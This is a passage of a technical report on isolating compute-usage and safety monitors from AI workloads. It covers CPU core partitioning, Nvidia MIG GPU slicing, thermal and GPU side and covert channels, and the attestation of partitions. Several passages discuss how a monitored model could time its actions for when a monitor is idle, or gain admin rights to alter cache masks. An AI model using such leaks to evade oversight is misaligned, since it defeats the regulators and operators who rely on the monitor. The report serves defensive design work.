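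A virtual machine runs directly on its core until it needs the hypervisor, for instance because it has accessed memory that the hypervisor has not yet supplied. Control then passes to the hypervisor in what is called an exit. In Quarantine, a small piece of hypervisor code on the virtual machine's core catches the exit and sends a message to the hypervisor's core, which does the work and replies. This code contains 297 functions, compared with nearly 12,000 in the full hypervisor. Quarantine also divides the last-level cache in proportion to the number of cores each party has.

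The basic operating-system tests ran 11.2 per cent slower under Quarantine than on the same AMD machine without Quarantine or the optional fixes. A web server using 10 to 28 hardware threads handled about 23 per cent fewer requests, partly because one thread was reserved for the hypervisor. Beyond 28 threads, the hypervisor's single thread could not keep up, and performance fell quickly.

Quarantine protects the hypervisor from its virtual machines. This suits a developer who trusts its own hypervisor and runs the monitor beside it, with the workload in a virtual machine. A regulator can't rely on this design, because the hypervisor assigns programs to cores, and an operator who controls the hypervisor can change those assignments at any time.

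### Core-gapped confidential VMs

Castes and Baumann wanted the same separation without trusting the hypervisor. The hypervisor still schedules a confidential VM, so it can interrupt the VM just after the VM has handled a secret and look for traces on the same core. It can also run an attacker's program on the core's other thread.

In Arm's and Intel's confidential VMs, trusted firmware runs every time a core enters or leaves the VM. Castes and Baumann modified Arm's firmware to enforce two rules, and call the result core gapping.

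1. When a virtual processor (a core as the virtual machine sees it) first runs on a physical core, the firmware binds the two together. It refuses to run that virtual processor anywhere else, or to run anyone else's on that core, until the virtual processor no longer exists.
2. The firmware never hands the core back to the hypervisor while the confidential VM exists. On an exit, it writes the reason into memory that both sides can read and alerts the hypervisor on another core. The hypervisor handles the request there and sends a message back.

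The system frees a core using a standard Linux procedure for taking a processor offline. Linux moves its tasks to other cores, and in the last step the freed core enters the trusted firmware instead of shutting down. Attestation covers the firmware, so a customer can check that the modified version is running.

Early tests produced many exits, mostly because of timer ticks. Castes and Baumann had the firmware handle the timer and the signals between virtual processors, which cut exits in a processor benchmark from about 37,700 to 1,300. They note that this also gives the protected machine a more trustworthy source of time. That would help a usage log, because an operator who controls the monitor's clock could make an hour of work look like ten minutes.

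Their speed tests ran without actual isolation from the host, because no Arm chip with the necessary security features was on sale. They used a simulator to check that the design worked and measured its speed on an ordinary Arm server. They compared it with an ordinary virtual machine because they could not run a conventional confidential VM on that server. Both setups had the same number of physical cores, but the core-gapped one reserved one of its cores for the hypervisor.

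Even so, the core-gapped version kept pace on work that mostly used the processor, and one hypervisor core could serve 63 dedicated ones. Redis, a program that stores data in memory and answers requests over a network, handled 9 per cent more writes per second and 13 per cent more reads. But the slowest 5 per cent of writes took at least 0.97 milliseconds, up from 0.60, because requests queued for the hypervisor's core. Throughput fell by 30 to 70 per cent when the hypervisor had to imitate a network card in software, but hardly at all when the virtual machine could use a card directly.

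This design greatly improves the monitor's confidentiality against an operator with administrator rights, which helps protect the signing key. It does much less for availability. A workload cannot take time on the monitor's core, but it might slow the monitor by producing so many exits that the hypervisor's core falls behind. The operator can also shut the monitor down. Castes and Baumann exclude denial of service and leaks through the last-level cache from their claims, and recommend cache partitioning to address the leaks.

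Intel's design is similar to Arm's, but its chips load only firmware that Intel has signed, so only Intel could add core gapping. AMD's confidential VMs have no trusted firmware that handles each VM exit on the core, and Castes and Baumann expect core gapping to be much harder there.

### Core slicing

*Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) proposes removing the hypervisor from the customer's cores. The paper notes that most virtual machines at Amazon and Microsoft already have a fixed set of cores and a fixed amount of memory, so the hypervisor does little while they run except keep them apart, which simple hardware could do instead.

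The design divides a server into slices, each with its own cores, memory and devices. The software in a slice has full control of its cores and runs at their highest privilege level. Filter registers on each core keep that software inside its slice by listing the memory addresses the core may use and the other cores it may interrupt. Once trusted software has set and locked these registers, no program can change them until the core resets.

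A separate management slice, preferably on a small processor of its own, creates and ends the other slices. To start a slice, it resets the chosen cores. Each core then begins executing at a fixed address, where a short trusted program sets the filters, locks them and starts the customer's operating system. Only a small trusted part of the management slice can trigger a reset. The rest, which decides who gets which cores, can end a slice but cannot look inside one or change its boundaries while it runs.

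Zhou and colleagues built a working version on a small board whose processor uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. The processor had four ordinary cores and a simpler one for management, and its existing memory-protection registers could be locked as the design requires. The prototype used these registers to restrict each slice's memory and interrupts and to stop slices from changing how the shared second-level cache was divided. Interference from a neighbouring slice made one test program take almost 50 per cent longer when the cache was undivided, but dividing the cache kept the slowdown under 5 per cent for every program.

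The board could not reset one core at a time, and it lacked the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach. Zhou and colleagues tested individual resets on a software imitation of the board. On the real board, they could either create fixed slices at start-up, which stayed locked until the whole board restarted, or leave the slices unlocked and rely on them to release their cores. Fixed slices would be too rigid for a cloud company but might suit a monitor very well, because an operator could not shrink or move the monitor's share without a restart, which would interrupt the log.

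A second prototype, on Intel Xeon processors, was built to compare speed and had no security isolation. It showed that slices avoid the overhead of virtualization, which was 10 per cent for a graph-analysis program and 12 per cent for a database. To make slices secure on Intel or Arm processors, the manufacturers would have to add the lockable filters and the separate resets. The extra circuitry seems modest. On a small RISC-V core, doubling the number of protection registers used 3 per cent more of the test chip's resources, and the resets used another 1.7 per cent.

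The trusted software is about 4,800 lines of code, which Zhou and colleagues think is short enough to formally prove correct. They do not claim to stop leaks like CrossTalk or leaks through power use and the memory bus. Like core gapping, core slicing does not guarantee that a slice keeps running.

### Carved-out cores in a commercial cloud

Amazon sells something similar under the name Nitro Enclaves. A customer's virtual machine can give up some of its cores and memory, and Amazon's Nitro hypervisor uses them to start a second, isolated virtual machine called an enclave. The hypervisor removes virtual processors from the original machine and gives the enclave the same number, according to Castes and Baumann, whose own method of freeing cores was inspired by Amazon's.

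The security of both machines depends on the Nitro hypervisor. This could be reasonable for a developer that rents its servers from Amazon. The developer runs the workload in the original machine and the monitor runs in the enclave, so a regulator who trusts Amazon has some reason to believe that the developer has not altered the monitor. The enclave would not protect the regulator against Amazon itself, and a company that trains models in its own data centre has no such third party to rely on.

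### Heat passes between dedicated cores

Cores on the same chip can pass heat to each other through the silicon even if they share no cache, memory or software. Masti, Rai and colleagues (2015), in *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms*, used this heat to send messages between two programs on neighbouring cores of an Intel Xeon server. The sender did heavy calculations to signal a one and stayed idle to signal a zero. The receiver read its own core's temperature sensor, which Linux made available to ordinary programs.

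At 750 milliseconds per bit, the channel carried 1.33 bits per second, and about 11 per cent of them arrived wrong. Masti and colleagues put the rate after error correction at 0.33 bits per second. That looks too low, since the error-correcting code they chose sends seven bits for every four bits of message, which would leave about 0.76. Either way, a compromised monitor could send out a 256-bit key in roughly 6 to 13 minutes. (The paper's headline figure of 12.5 bits per second is for two programs taking turns on the same core.)

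These rates are upper limits, because nothing else was running on the processor. Communication was also harder between cores that were farther apart. With one core between sender and receiver, the programs needed 1.5 seconds per bit and got 18 per cent of the bits wrong. With two cores between them, the receiver could not decode the message at that speed.

An honest monitor does not use heat to send messages, but its heat could still reveal information by accident. Masti and colleagues tried to identify which of five programs was running on an adjacent core from its heat. Their similarity test matched 70 per cent of pairs of recordings of the same decryption program, but it also matched 28 per cent of pairs that compared that program with the others. A workload might be able to detect when a neighbouring monitor is busy, which could help a model act while the monitor is idle. There is no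 sign that the workload could read a cryptographic key this way.

Heat carries information much more slowly than the other remaining paths. The interconnect channel that Paccagnella and colleagues built on desktop chips was about three million times as fast as the raw thermal channel.

### If the monitor has to take turns

An operator who does not want a core to sit idle whenever the monitor has nothing to do can let the monitor and the workload take turns on it, cleaning up between turns. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) work out what that cleaning involves. They built their system on seL4, a very small kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification, though the proof does not cover leaks through timing.

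They set five requirements for the kernel:

- It clears the first-level caches, the translation buffer and the branch predictor at every switch.
- It gives each group of programs its own copy of the kernel.
- It makes access to any kernel data that the groups still share take a predictable time.
- It makes every clearing take as long as the slowest possible one, since the time would otherwise reveal how much data the previous program had changed.
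- It blocks interrupts that belong to another group.

Ge and colleagues showed why separate copies of the kernel matter. They divided the cache between two programs but left both using the same kernel. One program could still signal to the other by choosing which kernel functions to call, because each function left a different pattern in the cache. Separate kernels reduced this channel from 395 bits per second to almost nothing.

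The last-level cache is too large to clear at each switch, so the kernel has to partition it. Ge and colleagues did this without way masks, using a method called page colouring. It reserves rows of the cache instead of columns, which the operating system can do by choosing the addresses of each program's memory pages. The number of separate groups of rows, or colours, is

$$\text{colours} = \frac{S}{w \times P}$$

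where *S* is the size of the cache, *w* is the number of ways and *P* is the size of a page. An 8 MB cache with 16 ways and 4 KB pages has 128 colours. With 1 GB pages, every page covers all the rows and there is nothing to divide, so an administrator cannot combine page colouring with the very large pages that made Intel's way masks work better.

Clearing the first-level caches took only about 27 microseconds on an Intel test machine, well under 1 per cent of the time if programs switch every 10 milliseconds or more. The cleaning did not close every leak on that machine. A channel through the second-level cache shrank from 2.7 bits per use to 0.05 but was still clearly measurable.

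Taking turns has one advantage over dedicated cores, because programs on separate cores run at the same time and can each sense how busy the other is keeping the memory bus. Ge and colleagues thought deliberate signalling over the bus was probably impossible to block on the hardware of the time. To confine a program that might be malicious, they therefore assumed that only one group of programs runs on the whole processor at a time.

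Whether dedicated cores are the better arrangement depends on whose secrets are at risk. If the regulator trusts the monitor's code and wants to protect its key from the workload, they probably are, because they remove most of the known accidental leaks. An operator may instead worry that an outsider's monitor will secretly transmit details of the operator's model. Dedicated cores would not necessarily prevent that, and the operator would do better to control the monitor's external connections.

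### The accelerator is outside the boundary

All these designs divide the host processor's cores, not the accelerator that does the AI arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues mention accelerators only as devices that a slice can own.

Core slicing and core gapping both work best when a virtual machine or slice can use its devices directly. If a workload has direct access to an accelerator, its commands go straight from its own cores to the accelerator, and a monitor on another core does not observe them. The monitor could relay each command, but then every command would cross between cores twice. The 30 to 70 per cent loss with the imitation network card suggests that this could slow the workload substantially, although the slowdown would be smaller for a workload that sends its accelerator a few large batches of work. Alternatively, the monitor could let commands go directly to the accelerator and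 read the accelerator's own activity counters, but its log could then be no more reliable than those counters.

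## Partitioning the accelerator itself

A monitor that has to run on the accelerator alongside the AI workload needs a reserved part of the chip. Nvidia has offered this since 2020 through Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature introduced with the A100 that divides a GPU into slices. A MIG slice takes up a much larger share of the GPU than one reserved core does of a host CPU, and enabling MIG disables the direct links between GPUs that large training runs need.

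### How MIG divides a GPU

A data-centre GPU does its arithmetic in units called streaming multiprocessors, of which Nvidia's H100 has 132. Each multiprocessor has its own small cache. They all share a larger second-level cache and the GPU's main memory behind it. The second-level cache is divided into many banks, and a switch called the crossbar carries requests from the multiprocessors to these banks.

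With MIG on, each GPU instance has its own multiprocessors and its own route to its own memory. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) lists the dedicated parts of that route as crossbar ports, cache banks, memory controllers and memory channels. This separation is stricter than that of Intel's cache masks, which let one program's reads find lines in another program's ways. Two GPU instances share no cache rows, so neither can evict the other's data by loading its own. Gu and colleagues confirmed this by experiment on an H100. Nvidia makes the stronger claim that each instance is "fully isolated with its own high-bandwidth memory, cache, and compute cores".

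MIG allocates multiprocessors in fixed clusters, and an A100 has seven. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) shows 19 permitted ways to divide them, from one instance with all seven to seven instances with one each. In the paper's tests, the speed of a large image-recognition model rose in proportion to the number of clusters it had. Even in an instance with all seven clusters, the model ran slightly slower than on the same GPU with MIG off.

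AMD's MI300X accelerators have a similar feature called Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX). Gu and colleagues sent AMD their findings about MIG but had no AMD GPU to test, so it is unclear whether CPX has the same weaknesses. Results on MIG also cannot be carried over to Google's TPUs, which have a different design.

### Sharing a GPU without MIG

Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at once without dividing the hardware. It merges them into a single context, roughly the GPU's equivalent of a running program. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) warn in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that users who distrust each other should not share a GPU this way, because MPS separates neither their memory addresses nor their errors. Wang and Oswald (2024) agree in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that it is unsuitable for such users. A serious error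 in one program can bring down all the programs in the context, so under MPS a workload could stop a monitor just by crashing.

Nvidia's virtual GPU software offers more separation. It gives each virtual machine its own share of GPU memory, and the machines take turns on all the multiprocessors. This arrangement also leaks information. Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked it in a cloud setting, where they revealed hidden opponents in a video game and identified web pages that virtual desktop users were visiting.

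A newer feature, Green Contexts, reserves multiprocessors for a program but leaves the memory system shared. Martín and colleagues give the smallest reservation on recent chips as eight multiprocessors. That is about 6 per cent of an H100 and less than half the size of the smallest MIG slice. A monitor could therefore take up less of the chip than it would under MIG, but a workload could still slow the monitor, and so reduce its availability, by keeping the memory busy.

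### The price of a slice

The smallest MIG instance has one of the GPU's seven compute slices, or about 14 per cent. Reserving one slice on every GPU in a cluster of 10,000 would take up the computing capacity of about 1,430 GPUs. By comparison, reserving one core on a 64-core host takes up less than 2 per cent of its cores.

The loss can be much larger, because MIG permits only certain instance sizes. For the A100, Martín and colleagues list sizes of one, two, three, four and seven slices. If the monitor uses one slice, the workload cannot have the other six as a single instance, though it can have one instance of four slices and another of two. A program that has to run in one instance would therefore lose three-sevenths of the chip, or nearly 4,300 GPUs' worth in the same cluster.

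The monitor also takes a share of the memory. For its B300 accelerator, Nvidia lists a one-slice instance with 34 GB and a seven-slice instance with 269 GB.

A program that only keeps a usage log needs far less arithmetic than this, and having its own slice would not help it measure the workload. MIG divides the GPU's performance counters between instances (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026, *PAGE404*), so a logging program that reads the counters in its own instance would mostly measure its own activity. It would work better on a host core, reading whatever activity figures the accelerator reports for the whole chip.

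A slice is more useful to a safety monitor that is a neural network, such as a small language model that checks a larger model's output. But the monitor cannot read the workload's memory from its own instance, so other software has to copy the output to it. If that software runs on the operator's host, the operator can decide what the monitor checks.

### Large training runs cannot use MIG

In a large training run, each GPU works on part of the data or part of the model, and the GPUs have to keep exchanging results. Within a server, they usually do this over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, using an Nvidia software library called NCCL.

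AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns customers that MIG instances on different GPUs cannot exchange data directly and that NCCL does not work with MIG. It says that training across several GPUs requires whole GPUs and refers customers to Nvidia's MIG guide. *A100 MIG inter-instance communication*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, quotes Nvidia's documentation, which rules out direct transfers between instances on different GPUs over both NVLink and PCIe, the standard connection between a server's components. According to the thread, even two instances on one GPU cannot exchange data directly.

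The limit also applies to the much newer B300, not just the A100. Nvidia instructs B300 users to turn MIG off when they want to use NVLink again. Nvidia's *Peer-To-Peer (P2P) CUDA Transfers* also excludes virtual GPUs based on MIG instances.

MIG is therefore unfit for large training runs, however secure it is. An instance can send data to other GPUs through the server's network adapter, but according to the forum reply this is much less efficient than turning MIG off, and the operator would have to manage without NCCL. Running a trained model that is too big for one GPU poses the same problem. MIG is practical for jobs that fit on a single GPU, such as running a small model or testing code that a model has written. Laws and treaties on compute mostly concern the largest training runs, so a monitor in a MIG slice would miss the jobs that regulators most want to measure.

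The restriction might still be useful to a verifier, because proof that a GPU had been in MIG mode for a whole month would be good evidence that it had not taken part in a large training run. The proof would have to cover the entire month, because an administrator can turn MIG on and off with a standard command.

### What the instances still share

MIG leaves some parts of the chip undivided, including the last-level translation buffer, which helps to find where a program's data is in the GPU's memory. The A100 and the smaller A30 have three levels of translation buffer. Each buffer in the first two levels serves only multiprocessors in the same cluster, so MIG separates these buffers automatically. The third level serves the whole chip, so instances share it. Nvidia does not document these buffers. Zhang and colleagues discovered the sharing when they measured the third-level buffer from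 inside an instance and got the same results as on an undivided GPU.

They then measured how fast two cooperating programs in different instances could pass messages through the third-level buffer. On an A30 divided in two, this covert channel carried about 31,500 bits per second, and it made no errors at about 18,000. On an A100 rented from a cloud company, the rate hardly changed when another customer trained a neural network on the same GPU, but it fell to about 25,400 when the sender's own instance was training one. The channel has little interference because each second-level buffer already covers up to 64 GB of memory, so ordinary programs rarely need the third-level buffer.

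In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues also identified which of six machine-learning frameworks was running in another instance, with no mistakes. They reported the flaw to Nvidia in October 2022, and Nvidia opened a ticket, but they had heard nothing more when they published in 2023. They built their own fix, which they say blocks the covert channel.

The shared buffer can affect speed as well as secrecy. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) treats the buffer as a performance problem because programs in different instances compete for its entries. A workload might use this competition to slow a monitor, but a monitor that handles little data should seldom need the buffer.

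Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in the second generation of MIG, on the H100. The cache partition stopped evictions between instances but did not stop memory barriers in one instance from affecting the others. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier reads and writes finish before its later ones begin. Launching a batch of work on the GPU triggers barriers, which affect the cache banks of every instance. A certain kind of memory read then takes about 0.7 per cent longer, which is enough for a program in one instance to detect launches in another. The pattern of launches differs between language models, and also changes when a model goes from reading its input to writing its answer. Gu and colleagues used these patterns to infer which model was running and to estimate the length of its input and output.

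Nvidia designed the second generation of MIG to work with its confidential computing feature for GPUs, but had not yet released the driver for that combination, so Gu and colleagues could not test it.

*PAGE404* is about Nvidia's GH200, a module that joins a 72-core Arm processor to a GPU of the H100's generation. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly. Hardware counters record how often it reads each region, and after 256 reads the driver normally moves the data into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters and that all MIG instances share them. One instance can displace a counter that another is using. This delays the move of the second instance's data, and the second instance can detect the delay. The instances in their set-up also shared the driver, so activity in one could delay moves in another.

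Nazaraliyev and colleagues built a covert channel from each effect. The table compares these channels with the one through the translation buffer. The values in the last column come from simple division and do not account for the extra bits needed to correct errors.

| What the instances share | GPU | Bits per second | Error rate | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level translation buffer | A30 | 31,470 | 0.21% | 8 milliseconds |
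| Access counters | GH200 | 8,500 | 1.5% | 30 milliseconds |
| Driver that moves the data | GH200 | 8,100 | 4% | 32 milliseconds |

Using more of the access counters raised that channel's rate to 15,500 bits per second, with about 5 per cent errors. The channel through the driver worked in only about half of the runs.

The driver's delays also revealed information about programs that were not cooperating. A spy program in one instance could identify, with about 94 per cent accuracy, which of 20 language models was running in another. Accuracy fell to 72 per cent when Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. For one small model, they could also estimate the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The spy could even identify programs that ran only on the processor, not the GPU.

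These tests were fairly easy for the spy. The language models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the token test used 20 prompts, processed one at a time. A server that handles many users' requests together would probably be harder to spy on.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it does not consider them a security issue, saying that the leak is coarse-grained and that customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require the attacker and victim to share an NVLink connection. They add that in systems with several GH200s, driver activity and memory operations can cause detectable delays without such a connection.

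That seems a good answer on NVLink, but it does not address the point about coarseness. The paper describes its demonstrations as mainly coarse-grained. It outlines a finer method that could estimate, to within 5 per cent, how often a victim accessed a region of memory, but presents this as a future attack.

As a remedy, Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest giving each instance its own access counters and isolating the driver for each instance. Nvidia's virtual GPU software gives each virtual machine its own driver, but Nvidia does not support it on Arm-based systems like the GH200. Separate drivers also may not be enough. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, another 2026 paper, *Migraine* by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, demonstrates leaks between MIG instances even when each belongs to a separate virtual GPU. Those leaks come from page faults, which occur when a program needs data that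 is not yet in the memory it is using.

Other leaks come from parts that have little to do with AI arithmetic. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found channels between MIG instances in the scaling of the GPU memory's clock frequency and in the video encoding and decoding circuits.

An operator could avoid sharing a chip by giving the monitor a whole GPU, but GPUs connected by NVLink can also leak to each other. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated a channel between two GPUs in an older Nvidia server that carried 3.95 megabytes per second, about a thousand times the rate of the channel through the translation buffer. The channel works because a GPU caches data from its own memory even when another GPU requested it, so the two GPUs compete for space in that cache. Partitioning the cache among programs on a single GPU does not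 prevent this. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found that traffic on NVLink also leaks information, even between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud.

### What the leaks mean for a monitor

In all these attacks, information leaked out of an instance. None of them let one instance read another's memory directly, and none altered a stored log. (Attacks that induce memory faults in GPUs are a different danger, and a more serious one for integrity.)

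Only compromised code inside a monitor would use the covert channels. The attacks on non-cooperating programs recovered coarser information, such as which model was running or roughly how much text it handled, and did not extract a cryptographic key. Keeping the monitor's key off the GPU and signing its records elsewhere can reduce the risk further.

As with heat between cores, even coarse information could help a workload to act while its monitor is idle. If the monitor is a small language model that checks samples of the workload's output, the launch patterns that Gu and colleagues measured, or the delays in *PAGE404*, might show when the monitor is busy. A model that can write and run GPU programs might be able to use this information, but one that only produces text could not, because the attacks require custom code that runs on the GPU and times its own memory accesses.

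The monitor could hide its activity by launching work at a steady rate, even when it has nothing to check. This would use more electricity but no more hardware, since the slice is already reserved for the monitor. Nobody appears to have tested this defense against these attacks.

Information leaks in both directions, so an outsider might learn from its monitor which model the operator is running and how long users' prompts are, even if MIG prevented the monitor from reading the model's parameters.

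One result bears on the accuracy of a log. Gu and colleagues used Nvidia's profiling tool to count the cache requests of a trivial program in one instance. The tool recorded about 2,000 requests when the other instance was idle and about 43,000 when it was constantly launching work. Almost all of the extra requests were memory barriers from the other instance, which the tool wrongly attributed to the program. A workload could therefore inflate the count logged for a neighbouring instance without tampering with the log. A monitor's designer could choose a counter that excludes barriers, but would have to test whether the neighbouring instance can distort that one too.

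MIG protects availability fairly well against an ordinary busy workload. Martín and colleagues divided an A100 into two equal instances and ran image-recognition models in both. They ran one at the fastest rate it could sustain, gradually increased the load on the other, and counted how often the first missed its deadline. They conclude that MIG provides a high level of isolation, but their second workload did not deliberately target the parts that the instances share.

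An operator with administrator rights can end the monitor's reservation by turning MIG off, without exploiting any of those shared parts. Nvidia lists superuser rights as a requirement for managing MIG.

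## Whether an outsider can check the partition

An operator who can turn MIG off with a standard command can also turn it back on before an inspection. Cache masks and core assignments are just as easy to change and restore. The argument for a partitioned monitor therefore holds only if nobody can change the partition unnoticed and a verifier can check that it is in place. Attestation is the obvious tool for this, but it works only if the chip's signed report covers the partition and remains accurate after signing.

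### Who sets the partition

The operator controls the operating system, the hypervisor and Nvidia's driver, which normally set all these partitions. A partition can therefore protect the monitor from a workload that lacks administrator rights, but not from the operator.

The operator can also undo a partition without changing the monitor's settings. In the earlier example of a 12-way cache, the monitor had the mask 0x003 and the workload had 0xFFC. If the operator changes the workload's mask to 0xFFF, the monitor still has its two ways, but the workload can now evict the monitor's data from both. Similarly, assigning the monitor to core 5 does not keep other programs off core 5. A verifier therefore needs to know about every program on the chip, not just the monitor.

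| Setting | Who normally writes it | What the verifier needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cache masks | Operating system or hypervisor | The mask of every class, and which class each program belongs to |
| Core assignment | Operating system or hypervisor | Which cores the monitor has, and that nothing else runs on them |
| GPU instances | Nvidia's driver | Whether MIG is on, the size of each instance, and who is using it |

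Arm's processors might allow a stricter arrangement. Arm's MPAM specification provides for separate copies of some partition registers in the Secure, Non-secure, Root and Realm address spaces. An ordinary operating system runs in the Non-secure space, so trusted firmware could perhaps keep the monitor's settings where the operator's system cannot write to them. The firmware would also have to stop the operator from giving its own programs a share that overlaps the monitor's.

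### How a chip proves what it is running

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (including the H100) and Blackwell GPUs (including the B200 and B300), the two generations before its newest, support attestation through a seven-step process.

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the GPU. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software, firmware or host system ever has access to this key.
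2. When the GPU starts, its root of trust checks that Nvidia signed the firmware, and loads nothing else. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that the hardware then prevents any change to the firmware until the next reset.
3. The GPU records a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware as it loads, which is called measured boot. The signature check is not enough by itself, because an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature.
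4. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number, called a challenge.
5. The GPU signs a report that contains the fingerprints and the challenge. The operator cannot pass off a report from last week as new, because it would contain the wrong challenge.
6. The verifier checks the signature by following a chain of certificates. Each certificate is a signed statement about who owns a public key, and the chain leads from the GPU's key up to a root certificate from Nvidia.
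7. The verifier compares the fingerprints with a list of the ones it expects.

The host processor in a confidential VM also produces a report. Nvidia runs an online service that checks both reports together, and it supplies a program customers can use to check a GPU's report themselves. Either way, the verifier has to trust Nvidia, which made the key, signed the firmware and published the list of expected fingerprints. Wang and Oswald make the same point about TEEs in general, and add that the security of TEEs is hard to analyse and prove rigorously. A treaty partner that suspects the chipmaker of helping its home government would learn little from a valid report.

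The verifier also needs to know that the GPU in the report is the one doing the work. Otherwise, an operator could use an idle GPU in another room to answer the challenge. Nvidia's design helps because the driver inside the confidential VM sets up an encrypted session with the GPU's firmware before attestation. If the verifier has also checked the driver, it has good reason to think the report comes from the GPU at the other end of that session.

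Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend that the host's owner check the hardware before starting any virtual machines and that the customer check it again from inside the confidential VM. The GPU then runs the customer's programs only after attestation succeeds, but this safeguard is meant for the customer and would not convince a regulator. According to Nvidia's release notes (2025), the driver waits for a "GPU-Ready" setting, which the attestation software turns on but users can also turn on by hand. An operator that is its own customer could therefore skip the check. A regulator would have to send its own challenge and examine the signed report.

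### Whether the report covers the partition

The three main technologies for confidential virtual machines (VMs) on server processors are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Each has its own report format, but all three formats are mainly meant to show that a VM started with the expected contents, on a genuine processor with known firmware. Wang and Oswald similarly describe remote attestation as a way to verify the "initial states" of protected programs.

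A cache mask or core assignment describes how the whole machine divides its hardware, and the hypervisor can normally change it while the virtual machine runs. An attestation report could therefore be accurate about the monitor's code without giving any information about the partition it runs in. A verifier should treat a partition setting as unchecked unless the vendor's specification for that report explicitly includes it.

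A report can also cover a partition indirectly, by identifying the code that enforces it. In Castes and Baumann's core-gapping design, for example, a verifier who knows that the modified firmware is running can infer that the monitor has exclusive use of its cores, so the report does not need to list those cores.

This indirect method requires the verifier to know what the firmware does. A matching fingerprint shows only that the firmware is identical to a reference copy. To check that the copy enforces the partition, the verifier would have to read its source code and confirm that it compiles to firmware with the same fingerprint. The method also depends on who may write the firmware. Nvidia's GPUs load only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so only Nvidia could add a rule that fixes the layout of the GPU instances.

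For GPUs, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe attestation as evidence that a device is genuine, runs the right firmware and has the right configuration. Nvidia also measures the configuration of the switches that connect the GPUs when eight of them work together in a protected mode. At least one operating mode affects whether attestation succeeds. A GPU can start in a developer mode that keeps encryption on but lets programmers read detailed performance counters. According to Nvidia's release notes, attestation clearly identifies a GPU in this mode and fails. Nvidia could presumably make attestation depend on the MIG layout too if customers or regulators asked for it.

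### Changes after the report

Suppose two server processors are identical except that one can lock its cache masks until the next reset, and that, to simplify verification, both list all their masks in the signed report. At 9:00, the operator starts both machines and gives the monitor two cache ways and the workload the other ten. At 9:05, the verifier sends each processor a challenge and receives a valid report with the right masks. At 9:10, the operator tries to give the workload all 12 ways.

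This attempt fails on the processor with the lock. The operator can remove the lock only by resetting the processor, which also stops the monitor. The attempt succeeds almost instantly on the other processor. The verifier still has a report with a valid signature, and everything in it was true at 9:05, but the partition no longer exists. The verifier would need a report that shows whether the masks are locked to tell the two processors apart.

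Nvidia describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", which is not enough for checking a setting that the operator can change at any time. A one-time check is reasonable for attestation's usual purpose, deciding whether to send secret data to a confidential VM, and for checking the GPU's firmware, which cannot change before the next reset.

There are three ways to deal with such changes.

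A chipmaker could lock the settings for cache masks or GPU instances until a reset, as the core-slicing design does with its filter registers. Resizing the partition would then require a restart, but a monitor's share should rarely need to change.

Even with a lock, the operator could reset the machine, run the workload without a partition, and then reset it again. The next report would look the same as the one before. To expose this, the monitor could create a new signing key each time it starts, keep it only in protected memory, and include the matching public key in the attestation report. A reset would destroy the signing key, so the verifier would see from the new public key that the monitor had restarted, and could ask what happened between the two runs.

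The hardware can let only attested firmware change the settings, which is how core gapping protects its core assignments. This is more flexible than a lock because the firmware can permit some changes and refuse others. The firmware could also record each change for the verifier. But the firmware becomes part of the trusted computing base, so a bug in it could let the operator change the partition. The attestation report must also include the firmware's version, so that the verifier can tell if the operator has reinstalled an older version without these restrictions.

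**Repeating the attestation.** If the report already includes the settings, this method needs no new hardware. Nvidia recommends "regular attestations" in its release notes. But each check shows the settings only at one moment. If the operator removes the partition for a fraction *f* of the time and the verifier makes *n* independent checks at random moments, the chance of catching the operator at least once is

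$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If the operator removes the partition 5 per cent of the time, a verifier who makes one random check has a 5 per cent chance of detecting the removal. Making two random checks a day for 30 days raises that chance to about 95 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the operator cannot restore the partition before the chip answers, which is a bad assumption for cache masks. The challenge reaches the chip through the operator's network and software, which can delay it, restore the masks and then pass it on. Writing a few registers takes far less time than the ordinary variation in internet delays, so the verifier would not notice. An operator who does this every time will pass every check.

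The chip could count changes to its partition settings and include the count in each report. A single check at the end of the month would then reveal any change made that month, as long as the operator could not reset the count unnoticed. But this also requires new hardware or firmware, and a chipmaker willing to add a tamper-proof counter could probably add a lock instead. Repeated attestation is therefore a useful supplement to the other two methods, but by itself it is a weak defence against a hostile operator.

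A developer that runs its own monitor can check the masks from time to time. A lock would still help against a model that has obtained an administrator's password, because the model would have to restart the machine it runs on before it could change the masks.

### How many GPUs confidential computing covers

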